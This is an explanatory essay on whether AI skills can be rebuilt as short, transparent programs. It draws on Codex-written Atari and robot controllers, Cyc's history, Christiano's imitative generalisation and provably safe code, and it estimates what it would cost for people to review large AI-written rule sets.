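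### Breakout, from 387 points to 864

Jiayi Weng maintains EnvPool, a library that runs games for AI training, and he wanted to test the games with little compute, without running a neural network each time. *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) describes how he asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to write players made only of rules. When he asked for a strategy that solves the Atari game Breakout, Codex wrote a mediocre player. It wrote much better ones when he told it to log every trial, save videos, look for the cause of each failure and simplify the code after each improvement.

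In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, and the highest possible score is 864. Codex picked out the ball and paddle by colour, then searched the console's 128 bytes of memory for the numbers that tracked them. Its program extended the ball's path, reflected it off the side walls and moved the paddle to the landing point. An early version scored 387, because it kept returning the ball in a loop that hit no new bricks.

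Codex first broke the loop by making the program shift its aim by up to 12 pixels, to one side and then the other, after 1,024 steps without a point. This raised the score to 507. The paddle also ran too far ahead of fast, low balls, so Codex made the program steer towards the ball's position three steps later, which raised the score to 839. The last 25 points came after many failed attempts. The shift in aim was now pulling the paddle away from the ball late in the game, so Codex made the program reduce the shift as the ball came close. Codex also allowed for the paddle drifting about two pixels after each command. The program then scored 864 in all three of its test games.

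This program is transparent in the strict sense. Each rule has a reason, and the scores of 387, 507 and 839 can be reproduced by following Weng's instructions for switching off the later rules. Codex then replaced the memory reading with colour detection on the screen image, and the program reached 864 again after 14,504 steps of play, a small number only because Codex had already worked out the strategy.

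Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, measured how long such programs are. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, revised Python programs for three Atari games over 20 rounds. The comparison is with DQN and PPO, two standard ways of training a network by trial and reward:

| Game | Lines of code | Program's score | DQN | PPO | Human |
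|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 131 | 21 | 20 | 19 | 15 |
| Breakout | 125 | 353 | 302 | 443 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 146 | 1,200 | 1,383 | 939 | 1,669 |

The usual network for these games has about 1.7 million weights, or 6.8 megabytes at 32 bits each. At 40 characters a line, 125 lines of code take up 5 kilobytes, less than a thousandth as much. But the network works from pixels, while the program gets a list of objects, with their positions, sizes and speeds, from other software, which isn't counted in the 5 kilobytes. Weng's image-only player suggests that this extra code is short for Breakout, where colour is enough to find the objects. Kuang and colleagues also wrote the outline of each program and put strategic advice in its comments, such as digging a tunnel to reach the valuable bricks at the top.

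According to *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (2026), the code that language models arrive at for these three games often consists of compact tricks specific to one game. A program for Breakout is therefore little help with Space Invaders, and a collection of such programs grows with every game. Even so, 57 programs of 5 kilobytes each would take up only 285 kilobytes.

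### Fifty-seven games

Weng then ran the same process on 57 Atari games without supervision. Codex made six attempts at each game, three using the screen image and three using the console's memory. Researchers usually scale Atari scores so that random play gets 0 and a human tester gets 1. With the better type of input for each game, the programs' median score was 0.83, compared with 0.80 and 0.98 for two versions of PPO. Taking the best of the six attempts at each game raises the median to 1.18, but that gives the programs more chances than PPO had.

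The programs did relatively well on Tennis, Bowling and Skiing, but much worse than PPO on Video Pinball, Road Runner and Star Gunner. They learned from fewer steps of play early on, though Weng doesn't count the computing that Codex used to read logs and write code. PPO after ten million steps is also a modest benchmark. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human baseline on all 57 games in 2020, after far more play. The results therefore show that heuristic programs can match an ordinary network with limited training, but the best networks remain well ahead.

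The clearest failure was Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to cross rooms full of traps to collect keys, with long stretches between rewards. One attempt scored 400 points, against more than 4,000 for a human tester, by replaying a fixed route of 86 manoeuvres without reacting to the screen. The route takes little space to store, but it works from only one starting position, and the program can't recover from a mistake. Weng thinks a better player would need search, long-term memory and manoeuvres that the program can recombine.

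### Controllers that contain a simulator

Weng also had Codex write controllers for simulated robots. Ant has four legs and eight joints and scores mainly by running forward. The first controller swung the legs in a fixed rhythm and averaged 2,291 over five runs. New timing, a more detailed swing and feedback on the robot's heading raised this to 3,162. Codex then kept the rhythm but added planning. Before each step, the controller tests dozens of small corrections to its next few movements in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and makes the first movement of the best sequence. This version averaged 6,006 over five runs, which Weng places in the common range for trained networks. A similar controller for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, averaged 11,837, also in the usual range.

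The simulator belongs in the description length of both controllers, since they can't plan without it. For Ant, the rhythm alone, without planning, scored about half as much as the full controller. A network for this task typically has about 10,000 weights, or 40 kilobytes at 32 bits, so each controller and its simulator together are almost certainly longer than the network they match. The controllers also need far more computation than the network. One setting that Codex tried compares 48 plans of eight steps each, so it simulates 384 steps for every real one. The plans are unusually reliable because the same simulator is used for both planning and testing. A real robot's model of the world would be less accurate.

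Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026), in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, had coding agents write programs for 13 simulated fluid-control problems, such as reducing the drag on a cylinder with small jets. The agents were not allowed to plan ahead with a copy of the simulator, read hidden variables or use a trained network. Each agent had the same number of simulated steps as were used to train the networks, including steps spent on abandoned trials. The best program beat the best trained network on eight problems, matched it on two and did worse on three. OpenAI supported the work, and its Codex was the main agent.

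Some of these programs are extremely short. One problem involves a thin film of liquid running past five jets, which have to keep it level. For each jet, the program looks at a stretch of the flow just upstream and computes four numbers: its average μ, its slope s, the bend κ in the middle and the value ℓ at the end. The slope is the last reading minus the first, and the average and the end value are measured relative to the normal flow. The program combines them into one description of the wave:

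σ = μ − 0.585s + 0.922κ − 0.228ℓ

The controller then waits 11 steps for the wave to reach the jet and pushes with a strength of −0.348σ, reduced by 5% for each jet along the row. A small correction and some smoothing complete the controller, which has about ten constants. For a version with ten jets, the agent kept the structure and changed the delay, the strength, the smoothing and the reduction from jet to jet. After about 500 practice episodes, the new program beat the best trained network on that version too.

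Another program reduced the drag in a turbulent channel by nearly 40% by applying two fixed coefficients at every point on the walls, while the best network reduced it by about 30%. Garnier and colleagues removed the program's steps one at a time, and the score fell each time, so little more can be cut from it.

The program for the cylinder with jets is less explicit because it multiplies each sensor reading by a separate number from what Garnier and colleagues call a learned vector, which is a small set of trained weights. It scored slightly below the best network. When the researchers extended the test from the usual 80 steps to 400, one trained network became unstable, but the program and another network did not.

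### When the program knows the rules

Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, compared programs and networks written by the same language models. The models had to play 20 unpublished puzzle games, each shown as a 64-by-64 grid of colours, so they couldn't rely on familiar solutions. They received each game's source code with about half the levels removed, and Lehmann tested the results on those levels. The models wrote either a Python player or the weights of a neural network, setting every number by design without any training. The four strongest models solved these shares of the test games:

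| What the language model wrote | One attempt | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Python program, free to simulate the game and search | 85–97% | 97–100% |
| Python program, no simulation or search | 40% on average | not tested |
| Python program with fixed loops and limited arithmetic | not reported | 91% on average |
| A network of the model's own design | 40–74% | 68–90% |
| Weights for a network of fixed design | 15–40% | 33–56% |

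On a single attempt, the unrestricted programs averaged 93%, while programs forbidden to simulate or search averaged 40%. Much of the unrestricted programs' strength therefore came from simulating the game, which requires a copy of its rules, just as the Ant controller requires a simulator. The 40% figure is a little uncertain because Lehmann relied on instructions and code checks instead of enforcing the ban, and also gave the restricted programs only 50 milliseconds per move.

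The programs with fixed loops did much better than that, though they also had feedback. Their loops could run up to 256 times, so they could still do much of what a search does. For example, a loop that spreads outward from a goal one square at a time finds the shortest way through a maze. The networks that the models designed had similar limits and averaged 79%.

Those networks were really programs. Lehmann found that 93% of their weights were exactly zero, and 90% of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. A typical one had 30,000 weights, which take up 120 kilobytes at 32 bits each. By a rough count, recording only the positions and values of the non-zero weights would take about 3 kilobytes. Measurements by Morris and colleagues suggest that trained language models would compress far less.

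Lehmann also trained the fixed-design network on the levels the models saw, and it solved at most 11% of the test games. This is weak evidence against trained networks, because the network had only 15 to 30 starting positions per game, while the models had the complete rules. The same network solved 90% after training on states from all the levels, including the test levels, so it was large enough to represent the skill. On 25 published games from ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to the ARC puzzles, the programs did worse, at 43–75%, but still beat the networks that the same models wrote.

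### Chess at four kilobytes and at twenty megabytes

Chess allows strength to be compared across a wide range of program lengths, because volunteers have rated hundreds of chess programs by playing them against one another. On the Elo scale they use, an engine rated 100 points above its opponent wins about 64% of the game points, and one rated 600 above wins about 97%. Programmers hold contests for engines whose entire code fits into 4,096 bytes. The best of these are rated very roughly 3,000 on the Computer Chess Rating Lists, one of the main volunteer projects, while Stockfish, the strongest free engine, is rated around 3,600.

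Until 2020, the chess engine Stockfish evaluated positions using rules written by chess programmers, such as penalties for weak pawns, with constants tuned over a very large number of test games. These rules made up about a quarter of its code (perhaps 100 kilobytes). In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network with about 10.5 million weights (21 megabytes). In a test of 60,000 very fast games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a lead of about 93 Elo points. Three years later the developers deleted the hand-written rules, which by then added almost nothing to the engine's strength.

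A four-kilobyte program gets most of the way to the trained network's performance, a few hundred kilobytes of code add several hundred points, and the 21-megabyte network adds another 93. One would expect this if a few rules accounted for most of the skill and many small details for the rest. But the network may not be the shortest way to gain those 93 points, since nobody has tried as hard to find a compact program that matches it.

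All these engines also search, examining up to millions of positions per second. In 2024 Google DeepMind researchers trained a 270-million-parameter network to choose moves without any search. It reached a rating of 2,895 on the website Lichess, which uses a different rating scale from the computer lists. Search lets a four-kilobyte program play very well by using computation on each move, as Lehmann's programs and the Ant controller do. The Stockfish network instead stores in its weights some of what the old rules could find only by looking ahead, because its developers trained it on the engine's own judgements after a search of moderate depth.

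### Photographs and robot hands

The programs that succeed work with images that are easy to interpret. Weng's players for VizDoom, a version of the first-person shooter Doom, find enemies and supplies by looking for patches of a certain colour or brightness. In the simplest scenario, picking up a medical kit at the right moment, the player averaged 0.94 over ten runs, while a version with direct information about the objects scored about 1.01. In a battle scenario, it averaged 557 points (range 440 to 715), but Weng gives no trained network's score for comparison. A colour threshold detects monsters fairly well because the game draws its objects in consistent colours, but no such threshold identifies beagles in photographs.

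Weng writes that he can't imagine a coding agent solving ImageNet in pure Python without a neural network, and he names this as the limit of the approach. If anyone tried it in 2026, the result is not well known. The nearest evidence is from the 2012 ImageNet competition, where AlexNet's five best guesses left out the correct label for 15.3% of the test photographs. The second-best entry, which used features designed by people, had an error rate of 26.2%. It also used a trained classifier to interpret those features, so it was not a heuristic program either.

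An attempt today would need to limit constants as well as ban training. The cylinder program shows that an agent can tune numbers by trial until a program of explicit rules contains a set of weights, and with enough weights the program is a network. As with replacing parts of a network, the useful measurement is performance against total length, including the constants. Lehmann also leaves the question open, because both the perception and the play in his games can be specified exactly. He suggests natural images as a test of whether language models can write networks for a task that has no compact program.

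Robots also depend on perception. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation called CaP-X, in which 12 leading language models wrote programs to control robots. The programs could call functions, for example to locate an object or move the arm. At the higher levels of the test, these included convenient functions designed by people, while at the lower levels the models had to build the behaviour from more basic ones. Success fell sharply as the researchers removed the human-designed functions.

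Gao, Zhou and colleagues blame the programs' inability to check what these functions return. If a function gives the wrong position for an object, the program carries the error into the next step. If each step of a ten-step task independently works 95% of the time, the whole task works about 60% of the time. Better code can combine the functions more effectively, but it can't make them more accurate. The functions that find objects are also usually trained networks, so the length of a robot program should include their weights.

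Trained robot networks also have serious weaknesses. The same paper reports that released models lose more than half their success rate after small changes in the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position, and nearly all of it when objects are in new places. Its proposed system uses such a network as one tool in a program that plans, checks each step and recovers from errors. Weng expects a similar division, with small networks for perception and code for rules, memory and safety limits.

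### Which tasks suit a written program

*From Code to Play* (2024) tested how well language models write programs for 29 game tasks, and found that results depended more on the task than on model size. Later experiments suggest which features of a task matter.

How well a program written from scratch matches a trained network depends partly on whether a few known quantities contain everything the program needs. Breakout needs only the positions and speeds of a ball and a paddle, and the liquid film needs four numbers per jet. Extra information can make things worse. When Garnier and colleagues gave an agent measurements from the whole flow around the cylinder instead of the usual sensors, its best score fell from −0.12 to −0.33. The agent had more possible rules to consider, and none of the new measurements proved reliably useful. Training a network routinely handles thousands of inputs,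 which gives it the advantage on photographs.

How well a written program does also depends on whether its failures reveal their cause. Codex could see in a video that the Breakout ball was looping, and could test a fix within minutes. Kuang and colleagues' program for Pong scored no more than 7 points when its only feedback came from short stretches of play, but reached the maximum of 21 when the feedback also included the result of a full game and written advice. In Montezuma's Revenge, most attempts end with a score of zero, which doesn't show which of hundreds of moves was wrong.

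The effect of rule length is less clear. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven AI systems write players for 12 games from a programming competition at Tsinghua University, and tested them against 1,920 programs that people had written for the competition. The strongest system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code, came first in five of the six games with the shortest rules and one of the six with the longest. No system came first in the other six games.

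In one of the more complicated games, Dorado, another system climbed from 41st place to second by finding errors in its own understanding of the game. For example, it had been sending several characters to one gold mine, which doesn't increase the yield. Its largest gain came from spending gold on two strong characters instead of spreading it over many. Other changes that looked reasonable dropped it below 40th place, and each time it went back to its best version.

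But the games with longer rules also had more opponents. The six games the AI systems won had 107 rival programs on average, and the six they didn't win had 213. Coming first among 213 is harder even if the game is no more complicated, so the number of opponents may explain the pattern as much as the length of the rules does.

Using the same method, Yang and colleagues counted 125 separate rules in Go, fewer than in any of the 12 games, which have between 219 and 1,008. Yet before trained networks, the best Go programs were only as strong as good amateurs, despite search and years of work by their programmers. Yang and colleagues say their count measures how long the rules are, not how hard it is to play well. So Go can have short rules and still have the long tail that Lillicrap and Kording expect.

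## Whether a long program can be transparent, and what AI authors and readers change

The written programs that matched trained networks were mostly short, and they did worst on skills that seem to have a long tail of rare cases. Some researchers think a program doesn't need to be short to be transparent. On this view, a system of millions of rules would be transparent, even though nobody could read them all, if people could read any rule they needed to and see what it does.

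### Expert systems and their upkeep

Programmers tried this approach in the 1970s and 1980s with expert systems such as MYCIN, Stanford's program for bacterial infections. Some of these systems worked well. In a 1979 evaluation, outside judges accepted 65% of MYCIN's treatment recommendations, compared with between 42.5% and 62.5% for each of five specialists from the Stanford faculty.

Keeping the rules up to date was harder. XCON, which worked out the parts needed for each computer that Digital Equipment Corporation sold, had about 6,200 rules by 1987. Its engineers changed roughly half of them every year because the products kept changing. XCON performed satisfactorily but became harder and harder to change. Anyone could still read a single rule, but it was difficult to tell what else an edit would affect.

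### Cyc

In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a much larger project of the same kind. Lenat thought expert systems failed outside their specialties because they lacked common sense. A medical program given a report of reddish spots on an old car may diagnose measles. His staff therefore wrote down things that everyone knows but that rarely appear in print. The examples in Lenat (1995) include the rules that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table isn't a table.

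*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), by Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, describes how the staff found these rules. They might take a sentence about leading a horse into a barn while its head was still wet, and ask how a reader knows whose head it was. The reader knows because horses have heads and barns don't. The staff would then extend the first rule to all animals and add others, such as that an animal has only one head, that two horses never share one, and that a horse keeps the same head for life. One pronoun could produce a dozen rules, and the staff checked each by hand.

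Cyc could explain its answers. Lenat and Marcus give the example of someone who sees their daughter take her first step. To work out whether this person is smiling, the program combines six rules, including that daughters are children, that people love their children and that people smile when they are happy. These steps fully explain its conclusion. Each rule is true only by default, so errors can build up. If each of the six held 95% of the time, independently of the others, the conclusion would be right about 74% of the time.

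Transparency also requires being able to predict what a change to the program will do, and this was much harder with Cyc. An early version inferred that a bronze statue was still a statue after someone had melted it, because bronze remains bronze when it melts. The rule about bronze was correct, but nobody had added one about statues. Cyc's staff also sorted the rules into contexts, such as a period of history or a religion, and in one version some contexts were 50 levels deep. Choosing the right place for a new rule could take a trained specialist several minutes.

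Liu's essay on the project's history, *Cyc*, counts 30 million rules, 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years, or less than seven dollars and about eight minutes of labour per rule. *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) quotes Liu as saying the plan was for Cyc, once it had enough rules, to start learning by reading and running its own experiments. Lenat repeatedly predicted that this was close, but it never happened. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) reported that when Cyc went on general sale, the company still had to interview each new customer's staff and add what they knew to the system.

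Cyc stalled partly because it reasoned too slowly. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that nobody has found a way to reason fast enough in a logic as expressive as Cyc's. Cyc's developers compensated by writing more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules, so the readable rules were only part of the working program. The form of the rules also limited Cyc. Lenat and Marcus doubt that even English can express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener, the kind of tacit knowledge Polanyi described.

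Liu found no evidence that Cyc had general intelligence, but also described the company as secretive and insular, so outsiders had little chance to test it. The project is good evidence that people can't write down common sense by hand at a reasonable cost, but weaker evidence about what a long program could do, because Cyc may have been too small. At ten words a rule, Cyc's 30 million rules would fill about 1.8 gigabytes, while the default file for Amazon's Ergo is about 350 times as large.

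### Agents that maintain the rules

Weng, whose coding agent wrote the Breakout player, argues in *Learning Beyond Gradients* that people abandoned rule systems mainly because they were hard to maintain. A rule added to fix one case breaks another, and after enough exceptions nobody dares to delete anything. With coding agents to do the repairs, rules that used to take too much work to maintain may now be worth keeping.

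Weng also thinks rules could help with catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on new data overwrites what it learned before. An agent can store old successes as tests and rerun them after every change. He doesn't claim this solves the problem, because a new rule can still break an old one that no test covers.

According to Weng, how hard a program is to maintain depends on its "coupling complexity", the number of interdependent rules, states, tests and past decisions that each change must account for. Length is a poor guide to this. A 500-line program of separate, well-tested parts may be easy to maintain, while an 80-line program whose lines all affect one another may be nearly impossible. If the agent only adds patches, the program becomes what he calls a "big ball of mud", so the agent must regularly merge them into simpler rules.

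Weng expects stronger models to manage higher coupling complexity, which could make programs less transparent. When people maintained rules, they had to keep the program simple enough to understand, or they couldn't change it safely. Agents may be able to maintain a program that no person can follow, in which case maintenance would no longer force anyone to write clearly. Someone would have to ask for clarity and test for it, perhaps by checking whether a human reader can predict the effect of a change. Weng's programs each control one game or one simulated robot, so they don't show how agents would cope with millions of rules.

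### A library in place of weights

In 2020 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, proposed writing what a model learns as text that people can read. His colleague Beth Barnes explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021). Suppose every husky in a collection of labelled photographs is on snow. A network may learn that a white lower half of the image means "husky", and then fail on a husky on grass. A person would think this rule absurd and prefer one about large, fluffy, wolf-like dogs, even though both rules fit the photographs equally well.

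Christiano's method searches for a text Z, such as a guide to dog breeds, that makes this quantity as large as possible:

log P(Z) + the sum of log P(label | photograph, Z) over all the labelled photographs

The first term is how plausible a person finds the text, and the second is how well someone who believed the text would predict the labels. Nobody has to study the whole collection to estimate either term, because models learn to imitate people's judgements of single examples. People then use the best text to label new photographs, and another model learns to imitate those labels.

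With logarithms in base 2, this measures description length, with human plausibility in place of brevity. If people find the rule about fluffy dogs a thousand times more plausible than the rule about white pixels, the fluffy-dog rule starts about 10 bits ahead, and it wins because both rules fit the training photographs. But if the white-pixel rule predicted each label better by a tenth of a bit, it would overtake the fluffy-dog rule after about 100 photographs.

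Christiano suggested that the text might run to trillions of words, with a network producing any passage on request. Two AI systems could then argue about a question in front of a human judge, each quoting the few passages that support its case.

Barnes calls the method a research proposal rather than an algorithm, and describes several obstacles. The text might take too long to read. Text also has no gradient to show which small edit would improve it. She thinks the biggest problem is that language may be a very inefficient way to express some knowledge. She imagines a blind person labelling photographs from written instructions alone. The text would have to explain how to find an edge by doing arithmetic on individual pixels, then how to build ears and tails from edges. People are also good at vision, and Barnes finds it much less clear how to write instructions for protein folding.

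Her alternative is to keep the network and attach notes on what each part detects, such as dog ears. The blind person could then work from the ears and tails that the network detects. But someone has to check that a neuron labelled "husky" doesn't really detect snow, a problem researchers already face when they try to decode networks. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a partly critical reply, also treats the form of the text as the central issue. Christiano later wrote that a text good enough to compete with a network would probably have to look a lot like the network's weights.

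Smaller versions of the idea already work. GEPA, a method from 2025, has a language model study records of failed attempts and rewrite the instructions for later ones. On several tasks this worked better than adjusting the weights with reinforcement learning. People can read everything GEPA learns, but a large network still has to interpret it, so the instructions are only a small part of the whole program.

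### Code that comes with a proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose a way to rely on a program that nobody has read. AI systems, including neural networks, would discover how to do a task. AI would then rewrite the method as ordinary code and attach a mathematical proof that the code meets a specification written by people. Secure hardware would run only code that has a valid proof.

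Tegmark and Omohundro argue that neural networks are good at learning because small changes to their weights have small effects, so training can improve them gradually. A search through ordinary programs can't rely on such gradual improvement. They think this advantage disappears once training is over, and that traditional code could then do the same job equally well. An AI might write the code from its own knowledge, as scientists do when they turn an understanding of gravity into equations. They worry that this may take human-level intelligence, so the method could arrive after the systems it is meant to control. Alternatively, a second AI with access to the first one's weights could translate what the first has learned into code.

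Proofs can greatly reduce how much people have to read. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a 300-line Python checker that can verify any proof in standard mathematics. A person could read the checker and the specification and leave a billion lines of code and proof to machines. Proofs are also getting easier to produce. In July 2025 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad with computer-checked proofs.

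The specification is the harder part. Some properties are easy to state precisely, such as Tegmark and Omohundro's example that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But a proof that a program recognises beagles would need an exact definition of which pixel patterns show a beagle, and that definition would be as hard to write as the program. Even ordinary software can need a long specification. Engineers proved the operating system kernel seL4, which has about 8,700 lines of C, correct against a specification of about 4,900 lines. When a task is too hard to specify fully, people could still prove narrower properties, such as that a medical program never recommends more than a certain dose.

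Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, since computers have a finite number of states. But a proof can be too long to use. A device with one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, so checking them one by one would never finish. A shorter proof must use some structure in the program. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that language models look far too messy for easy verification, so they want to replace the models with code. If a model is messy because its task has many unrelated details, clean code for the same task would contain those details too. The experiments that swapped parts of language models for formulas or programs give little reason to expect a translation without loss.

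### Reading a gigabyte of rules

Suppose an AI translated some skill into one gigabyte of plain rules. At six bytes a word, including the space, that is about 167 million words, or about 8.3 million rules if a rule averages 20 words.

| What one person reads | Amount | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every rule once, at 250 words a minute | 167 million words | 5.6 working years |
| Every line with a code reviewer's care, at 200 lines an hour | 25 million lines | about 62 working years |
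| A random sample of 1,000 rules | 20,000 words | 80 minutes |
| The rules behind one decision, if there are 50 | 1,000 words | 4 minutes |

Even a person who read every rule would not know how the rules affect one another, since 8.3 million rules form about 35 trillion pairs. Machines would have to do most of the reading. At three dollars per million tokens, a language model could read the whole gigabyte for under a thousand dollars.

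A program that only machines have read is transparent in a much weaker sense. If the competent reader in the definition could be any AI, a sufficiently capable one might explain a network and predict its behavior directly from the weights, and translating the network into a program would be unnecessary. The translation is worthwhile only if people can check an AI's explanation of the program.

Supporters of long programs reply that people need to read only the parts that bear on a decision. The US Code of Federal Regulations has roughly 100 million words, and probably nobody has read all of it. Each side's lawyers find the sections that apply to a case and look for any the other side left out. Christiano's debating AI systems would play much the same roles.

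This reply is strongest for formal code, because the software that runs the rules can record each one it uses, and a person can read that record without trusting any AI's summary. If the rules are in ordinary language, a model has to decide which ones apply. Barnes notes that her method needs an aligned model (one that reliably does what people intend) to read the text and pick out the relevant parts. That model would itself be a network that people have to trust, which the rules were supposed to make unnecessary.

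A record of the rules used also leaves out any rule that should have applied but didn't exist, like the missing rule about statues. The record can be far longer than the program, too. A four-kilobyte chess engine may examine millions of positions before choosing a move, so a complete account of one move would take longer to read than the engine's code.

Readable rules also need meaningful terms to be transparent. Trieu and Son converted a tiny network into logic rules. The network compares two bits, and one rule gives the answer 0 if the first node of the second hidden layer is at most −0.372. Anyone can apply this rule, but it doesn't show what the node represents, so a gigabyte of such rules would be no clearer than a file of weights.

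Random sampling can show whether the rules are good on the whole. If someone reads 1,000 rules chosen at random and finds no mistakes, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the rules are wrong. But with 8.3 million rules, almost 25,000 could still be wrong. If someone had hidden one harmful rule among them, her chance of finding it would be about one in 8,300.

AI reviewers can read all of a long program, but they may miss the same faults. If each misses 10% of faults and their mistakes are independent, three reviewers together miss one fault in a thousand. If they are copies of one model and all miss the same faults, the three together still miss 10%. Researchers could measure this by planting faults in a large program and counting how many the reviewers find.

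### Three limits on an AI-led rebuild

An advanced AI rebuilding a neural system in readable form would be limited by how much information the task contains, how hard it is to find a program, and how hard that program is to read. Greater capability would affect each limit differently.

No AI can reduce the information that a task contains. If thousands of facts or rare cases share no pattern, a program that gets them right has to store them, as the theorems about description length imply. A more capable AI might find a pattern that people had missed, which would show that the task contained less information than they thought. It could also move facts into a database or settle for lower accuracy, but the database would still have to store the facts, and a less accurate program would do a different task. Ergo's weights can hold at most about 500 gigabytes. English carries only about one bit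 per character, so that much information would take up around 4 terabytes as ordinary prose, and one person would need about 22,000 working years to read it. The weights may hold much less information than that, and a terser notation would shorten the text.

Greater capability should help most with the work of finding a program. Cyc's staff put 2,000 person-years into work that a language model could now draft in days, though checking the drafts by hand at one minute a rule would still take 250 working years. A capable AI can also divide a problem into parts. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that searching for two short proofs separately takes exponentially less computation than searching for one proof twice as long. If each half has 20 yes-or-no choices, searching the halves separately means trying about 2 million combinations, compared with about a trillion for the whole. This works only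 if the task has parts that can be solved and tested separately.

Even a very capable AI would be unable to find some short programs, such as the one for an addition table that a good pseudo-random generator had corrupted. If the generator's seed had 128 bits, a computer trying a trillion seeds a second would need about 10^19 years to try them all, so the AI would have to list the corrupted entries instead.

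More capable AIs can read long programs easily, but people still read about 250 words a minute. An AI could reduce what they need to read by organising the program well, picking out the relevant rules or proving that the program meets a short specification. A proof is the safest of these because people can check it without trusting the AI, but it covers only properties that someone can state precisely. An AI could also write and maintain programs that are much harder for people to follow, and it would probably do so if it were instructed to optimise only for performance.

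A shorter program isn't always quicker to understand. An AI might compress thousands of rules into a few by inventing concepts that people don't have, and readers would need to learn those concepts before they could understand the program. Similarly, the basic equation of quantum mechanics fits on one line, but students spend years learning the ideas they need to use it.
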